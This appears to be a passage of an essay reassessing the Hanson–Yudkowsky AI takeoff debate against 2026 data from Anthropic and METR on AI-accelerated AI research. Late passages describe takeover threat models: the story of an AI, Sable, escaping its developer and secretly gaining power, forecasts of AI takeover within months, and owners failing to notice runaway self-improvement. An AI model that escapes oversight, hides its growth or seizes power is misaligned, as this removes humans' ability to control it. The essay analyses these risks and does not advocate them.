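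Yudkowsky thought AI needed only a few deep insights to reach human level, while Hanson thought it needed thousands of small ones as well. 1a3orn sided with Hanson, partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. A reader disagreed, saying that the transformer was a very simple idea and that GPT-4 was mostly a matter of more computing power and the engineering needed to use it.

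Both descriptions can be true of the same system. 1a3orn points out that a rocket depends on a few principles and has thousands of parts. Counting the principles favors Yudkowsky and counting the engineering work favors Hanson, but neither man said in advance which he would count.

The 2017 discussion of AlphaGo Zero offers a better test. A reader who found Hanson's model more convincing named two things that would move them towards Yudkowsky's: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and long-run data showing that AI systems were becoming more capable without becoming more complex. The GPT models provided much of that data. GPT-3 is mostly one very large transformer, so its design is arguably simpler than AlphaGo's, yet it can do far more things.

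I think this is Yudkowsky's best point, though the book does not state it clearly. Hanson said in 2017 that simple general tools would not be enough and that broad systems would need complicated combinations of them. Judging by language models, one general tool can handle a much wider range of tasks than he expected. But whoever finds the next tool will not necessarily get far ahead of everyone else, because a simple design is easy to copy.

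### Who can claim to have been right?

In late 2021, Yudkowsky told Christiano that his own predictions had matched events better than Hanson's. Garfinkel disagreed. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he argued that people should not give Yudkowsky's very high estimates of AI risk more weight than those of other thoughtful people who had studied the subject for a long time.

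Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked examples that reflected badly on Yudkowsky. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and probably cause human extinction. In 2001 his institute guessed that its own AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

In 2011 Yudkowsky described his typical scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team adds a few deep insights to published work and writes an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. When Hanson asked about growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, Yudkowsky said that sounded wrong except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He expected the AI to reach a critical point after some years of work, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and more after that.

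Garfinkel thought such an extreme forecast needed much stronger support than it had. One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that the human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the instructions for building a mind cannot be very long. Garfinkel accepted that about ten million lines of code might be enough to train a system with human abilities. But a short program may still need enormous computing power to run, so its length does not show that insight is what researchers lack. He added that Hanson's emphasis on computing power and data fitted the following decade better, although Hanson "very clearly wasn't envisioning something like deep learning either".

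Many readers objected, pointing out that Yudkowsky had long since disowned his earliest writing and that the 2001 forecast had been presented as only a guess. One commenter wrote that people who do original work inevitably have mixed records, and that most others have cleaner records only because they never made large claims. Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he chose the examples and either dropped his conclusion about deference or defended it properly. He still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

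A list of chosen mistakes can show that someone is sometimes badly wrong, but not how often. Only the third example helps compare Yudkowsky with Hanson, and it contains two predictions that need separate scores. The one about a small team with little computing power has done badly. Christiano remarked that AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts, and that nine people taking over the world looked, if anything, less likely than in 2008. The other prediction, that an AI able to do AI research would improve within weeks, is still open because it concerns what happens after an AI gains that ability.

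Deep learning arguably contradicts both men's predictions. Hanson put his hopes in hand-entered knowledge, and Yudkowsky had ruled out AI that its builders could not explain. One of Yudkowsky's defenders says his main objection to neural networks was that they are inscrutable and therefore hard to make safe, which remains true. But Yudkowsky had also expected them to fail, so this defense supports only part of his position.

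One reader of 1a3orn's review divided the credit instead, and I find this division the most convincing. The reader favored Yudkowsky for expecting very general architectures and taking early arrival seriously, and Hanson for expecting computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world.

### How much a score can show

The debate's wording is loose enough that readers can choose the winner afterwards. "Architecture" can mean the few ideas behind the transformer or the whole training system. Hanson looks foolish if "content" means Cyc's database and farsighted if it means the text of the Internet. A later reviewer of 1a3orn's post compared this with astrology, in which the skill lies in writing things that people will later read as correct predictions. If people still disagree about whether a prediction came true after the evidence is in, it may have been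 too vague to test.

Hindsight also affects which claims reviewers score. By 2023 it was clear that computing power had mattered, so a reviewer would look for what each man had said about it. Yudkowsky had discussed it at length and Hanson only briefly, which gave Yudkowsky more chances to be wrong. Similarly, people remember the car-design argument because GPT-3 seemed to support it.

1a3orn concluded that forecasters should not rely heavily on concepts that have not yet produced successful predictions. Yudkowsky based his views on computing power on human evolution and skull size, and they mostly proved wrong. Hanson used ordinary economic reasoning to predict that designs would converge and improvements would spread, and he was right. These results support Hanson's rule, but they come from very few cases. The two predictions about sharing nearly count as one success, because both depend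 on designs becoming more alike.

The overall score depends on this sort of choice. Suppose each of the five claims with a clear verdict counts as evidence by a factor of two for the man who got it right. Hanson wins three and Yudkowsky two, so the evidence favours Hanson by a factor of two overall. If the two claims about sharing count as one, the evidence favours neither man. If emulation then counts for less, because neither man was confident about it, the evidence slightly favours Hanson again.

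## Whether AI now speeds up its own development, and who gains

For a long time nobody could test any part of Yudkowsky's foom prediction, because AI did so little AI research. By late 2026 there were figures, mostly about speed, from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Hanson also expected very fast growth, so a faster pace counts against him only if one project keeps the gains.

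### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives the best-known figure. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The 80% covers only lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The company's leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

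AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

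There are good reasons to distrust such answers. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and thought its staff survey provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. In METR's own early-2025 trial, open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR thought the real gain could be much larger, since the trial may have missed the developers and tasks that benefited most.

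Favaro and Clark also describe tests closer to research. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These gains depend on how slow the original code was, so they don't mean that real training runs became 52 times as fast.

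In another test, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored the results by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

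People still seem to have an advantage in choosing what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. For 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Both samples are selective, so neither percentage shows how Claude compares with researchers overall. The second result does suggest that a company would lose a lot by letting Claude replace its researchers' good decisions.

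InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports a later Anthropic estimate that, by August 2026, Claude was completing 26% of the company's AI research and development with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. If these ratings are roughly right, the increase over five months is very large, but people were still closely involved in about three-quarters of the work.

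### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

A company can automate a lot of work without making faster progress, for instance if the automated tasks weren't holding it up. METR therefore studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

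The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. On this index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

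This is much better evidence than the staff surveys, but outsiders can't check most of it. METR said that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Either problem would make the speed-up look larger than it was.

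The estimate also depends heavily on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady rate of progress. Anthropic's previous estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models.

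Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold.

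Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reconciles the two statements by treating the first as a claim about one model and the second as a claim about where Anthropic expects its research to go. Anthropic said it based the second on future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing is therefore partly a forecast, and METR's estimate remains the better evidence that the pace had already doubled.

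### Faster researchers and faster progress

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for other uncertainties.

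Finding better algorithms takes both thinking and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments),

leaving out a constant. If AI doesn't increase the computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises her guess to about 10, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported that they were about 12 times as productive.

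The match provides little support for either figure. METR considered the staff reports very weak evidence because people answered informal polls with little effort. Cotra's result also depends heavily on the equal weights. A speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times would require 4 to 5 times as much labour if labour's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, but about 20 to 40 times as much if it were 0.3.

If Cotra's figures are roughly right, though, they count against a foom in weeks, because researchers who work ten times as fast are making progress only twice as fast. Thorstad expected this sort of bottleneck. Anthropic has run into another, since Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

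### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace does not by itself show that self-improvement has become explosive. In the earlier equation, *dI/dt = cI^k*, AI assistance could raise the basic speed *c* while *k* stayed below 1. The faster pace would then fade unless people kept adding researchers and computers.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate how close AI is to a self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. They calculated that this requires each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated that the actual gain per point had been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

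Compounded over ten points, a gain of 9% per point multiplies research productivity by 2.4, and a gain of 15% multiplies it by 4. Cunningham and colleagues based the 9% on gains reported by AI engineers, so it is too high if the engineers exaggerated. But they also thought the return had been rising, so the average since coding agents arrived may be too low for the newest models. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

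The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical, estimating in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues put that factor at about 1.7. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists Naam's main reasons: AI could automate only short pieces of research, each gain in ability should help less than the last, further progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and there was no sign of acceleration yet.

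METR's report undermines the last of these reasons, at least for Anthropic, but not the others. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that each unit of AI progress was costing more, and concluded that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research is like mathematics, where AI has recently improved so quickly, in that a very persistent system can work through many fairly easy problems. If he is right, many such problems may remain that human researchers never had time for.

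METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in this conclusion.

According to Cotra, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A crude calculation gives a similar date if the pace doubles each time Anthropic makes what used to be two years of progress. Anthropic made the first two years' worth in the year to October 2026, so the next two years' worth would take six months, the next three months, and so on, and the pace would become infinite in October 2027. Yudkowsky's example of the chip engineers who run on their own chips uses the same arithmetic.

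But METR measured only one doubling. Its main estimate compares a single rate before October 2025 with a single rate after it, so it cannot show that the rate will double again. Hanson had two or three past speed-ups to extrapolate from. To test whether the loop sustains itself, an AI company would have to see whether the pace keeps rising without adding researchers or computers, and none has run that experiment.

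Several forecasters changed their views anyway. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz also writes that Paul Christiano, who had defended a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky in 2021, now thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. A takeover that soon would leave no time for the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano had expected to come first. Mowshowitz put the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at less than 50%.

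These predictions add little evidence, because they come from people who interpret the same graph differently. Even the most alarming one has a timescale of months to a year. Yudkowsky predicted weeks or hours, but for an AI that had already reached a critical point.

### Who keeps the gains

The evidence on locality so far favors Hanson. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another on public benchmarks since 2023. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A year earlier, it had estimated a delay of roughly a year, though with a different method. A company with only a three-month lead over models the public can download does not fit the 2008 idea of an UberTool.

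The speed-up does not seem to be confined to Anthropic. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its systems were regularly completing research tasks that would take its staff days. Favaro and Clark also treat Anthropic's lead as fragile, writing that a pause by one laboratory alone would mainly change which company was in front.

Estimates of the delay between models have a serious weakness because they compare only released models. One of the unreleased models in METR's report finished training in July, and the public still could not use it in November. A rival that matched Anthropic's best public model would therefore still be months behind what Anthropic's researchers were using. Other companies also hold models back, so this is stronger evidence of a gap between the leading companies and everyone else than of a gap among the leaders.

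A constant delay also matters more as progress gets faster. If the pace doubles, a rival three months behind lacks what used to be six months of progress. If it rises tenfold, the rival lacks two and a half years' worth. For Hanson to be right about locality during a very fast takeoff, copying has to speed up along with research. AI might speed up copying by helping followers too, but they still need time to learn what the leader did and train their own model.

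Secrecy could slow rivals down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that details were redacted from METR's report because they were commercially sensitive and publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This gives some support to both sides of the debate. Anthropic thinks its methods would work for its rivals, as Hanson predicted, but it also thinks it can keep those methods secret, which a local takeoff would require.

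Anthropic now resembles UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, in using its best tools to build better ones before it sells them, but it differs in most other respects. It depends on chips that other companies make, sells its models to the public, and was preparing to sell shares. Each of these gives outsiders some of its gains or some information about its work. A company that expected to take over most industries by itself would have less reason to do these things, unless it needed the money for the takeover.

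Computing power may concentrate the gains more than secrecy does. Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and other researchers published a paper on this in 2026, writing in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom, they argue that full automation of AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models. They warn that a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or country, but accept that hardware limits, diminishing returns or the difficulty of full automation could prevent an intelligence explosion.

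The mechanism is plausible because a company can run only as many artificial researchers as its computers allow. A competitor who steals the design but has a tenth of the computers gets a tenth of the researchers. But nobody has yet shown that this is widening anyone's lead, and several companies own enormous numbers of chips. If it does concentrate the gains, the most likely winners are a handful of very large companies. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described that outcome in much detail. The gains would be less widely shared than Hanson expected, though this would still be far from a basement project taking over the world.

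### No new growth mode yet

Hanson's own forecast is easier to check. World output still grows by roughly 3% a year, with no sign yet that growth is speeding up towards the annual doubling he predicted.

The current growth rate doesn't help us choose between Hanson's forecast and Yudkowsky's. It is hardly evidence against Hanson, because his central date was around 2075 and he expected little warning. Yudkowsky would also predict it, since an AI in a foom could transform the world before economists had collected a year of data.

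If METR is right, AI research sped up at one company well before the world economy did. This fits Yudkowsky's view slightly better, because he expected the change to begin inside an AI project. But AI would be unlikely to affect every industry at once in any case. Software changes much faster than factories, and Favaro and Clark point out that recursive self-improvement could not reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

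Growth could also begin in software and then become shared. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), full automation of software research plus 5% automation in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, partly because higher output pays for more research. Almost anyone but Yudkowsky would consider that fast, and it would need the rest of the economy to take part.

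### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

All these measurements come from language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that they may have little bearing on the AI that eventually matters. He expects researchers to discover a different, much more powerful type of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's. He thinks it could still produce something like Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement".

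Byrnes notes that people invented language, science and technology without anyone to copy. He takes this as evidence that a fairly simple learning algorithm can work out almost anything, and he doubts that language models have one. Language models became useful long before they could rival people because they began by imitating human writing. An AI that had to work everything out for itself would lack that head start, so it might look like a toy until it was nearly as capable as a person. By then it would need very little further research to become superintelligent. He also expects it to need far less computing power than today's models. He therefore thinks the takeoff could be sudden even without recursive self-improvement.

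This argument is serious because it explains why gradual progress in language models would not carry over to the kind of system Byrnes means. In Yudkowsky's terms from 2008, the cause of the trend would have changed. But Hanson could compare the argument to that of the imaginary software manager, who always has a reason why the next project will be different. Byrnes has one real example of such a system, the human brain, but no example of anyone building one.

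The history of deep learning gives some reason for doubt. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and most people first noticed language models when ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Companies now have much more money and computing power to try a promising new method, so the next delay might be shorter. But they watch each other's research closely, and many of them would try the method at the same time.

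Low computing costs would count both for and against locality. If a brain-like AI could run on a few ordinary machines, a small group could build one without the large companies noticing, but other small groups could copy it just as cheaply. The first group would win only if it developed its toy system into a superintelligence before anyone else learned how the system worked. By the time such an algorithm appears, the established companies may also have millions of artificial researchers built on language models, which could find the algorithm first or help defend against whoever did.

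Byrnes's premise would be wrong if language models and their direct descendants took over AI research completely and kept improving. Anthropic's results from 2026 suggest some movement in that direction, but its models are still worst at deciding what is worth trying, the part of research that would matter most to Byrnes.

### Which observations would decide it

Both Hanson and Yudkowsky have developed their positions since 2008. In "AI Risk, Again", a post from early 2023, Hanson argued that a sudden takeover needs an unlikely combination of events. One system would have to find a far better way of improving itself than anyone else had found, its owners would have to miss what was happening, and its goals would have to change so much that it turned on them. Anthropic's figures are relevant to the second condition because the company noticed the acceleration, invited outsiders to measure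 it, and told investors. However, METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret their own data.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, includes a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that built it. Sable first spreads in secret and gains power by using people and existing technology. It puts off redesigning itself because it cannot be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals, and it becomes vastly more intelligent only later. In 2008 Yudkowsky usually put self-improvement before the takeover. He still expects a single AI to win, but his case now depends less on how quickly an AI can improve itself.

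Many observations from 2026 therefore fit both men's views. Both would expect AI to write most of an AI company's code eventually, and research to speed up as a result. Hanson could accept METR's figure of a twofold speedup, or even a tenfold one, as long as rivals sped up too.

The delay between the leader and its rivals is a better test, provided that someone measures it on unreleased models. If the delay shrinks as progress gets faster, that supports Hanson's account of copying and leaks. If it stays at several months while the pace rises tenfold, one project could get far ahead even if rivals copy as quickly as before. Another useful measure is how much of the acceleration continues when computing power stays fixed, since a foom within weeks leaves no time to build a new chip factory.

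The gradual progress so far is compatible with Yudkowsky's forecast, because he always said that the explosion would begin above some threshold. Fermi's reactor likewise gave increasingly strong but harmless readings until the multiplication factor passed 1. But the forecast would be untestable if the threshold moved whenever AI reached it. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the real foom to begin when an AI could do AI theory as well as its programmers, a point Claude had not clearly reached by November 2026. If some AI does reach it, and several companies then keep improving their AI at similar rates for years, he will have been wrong about the central claim of the debate.
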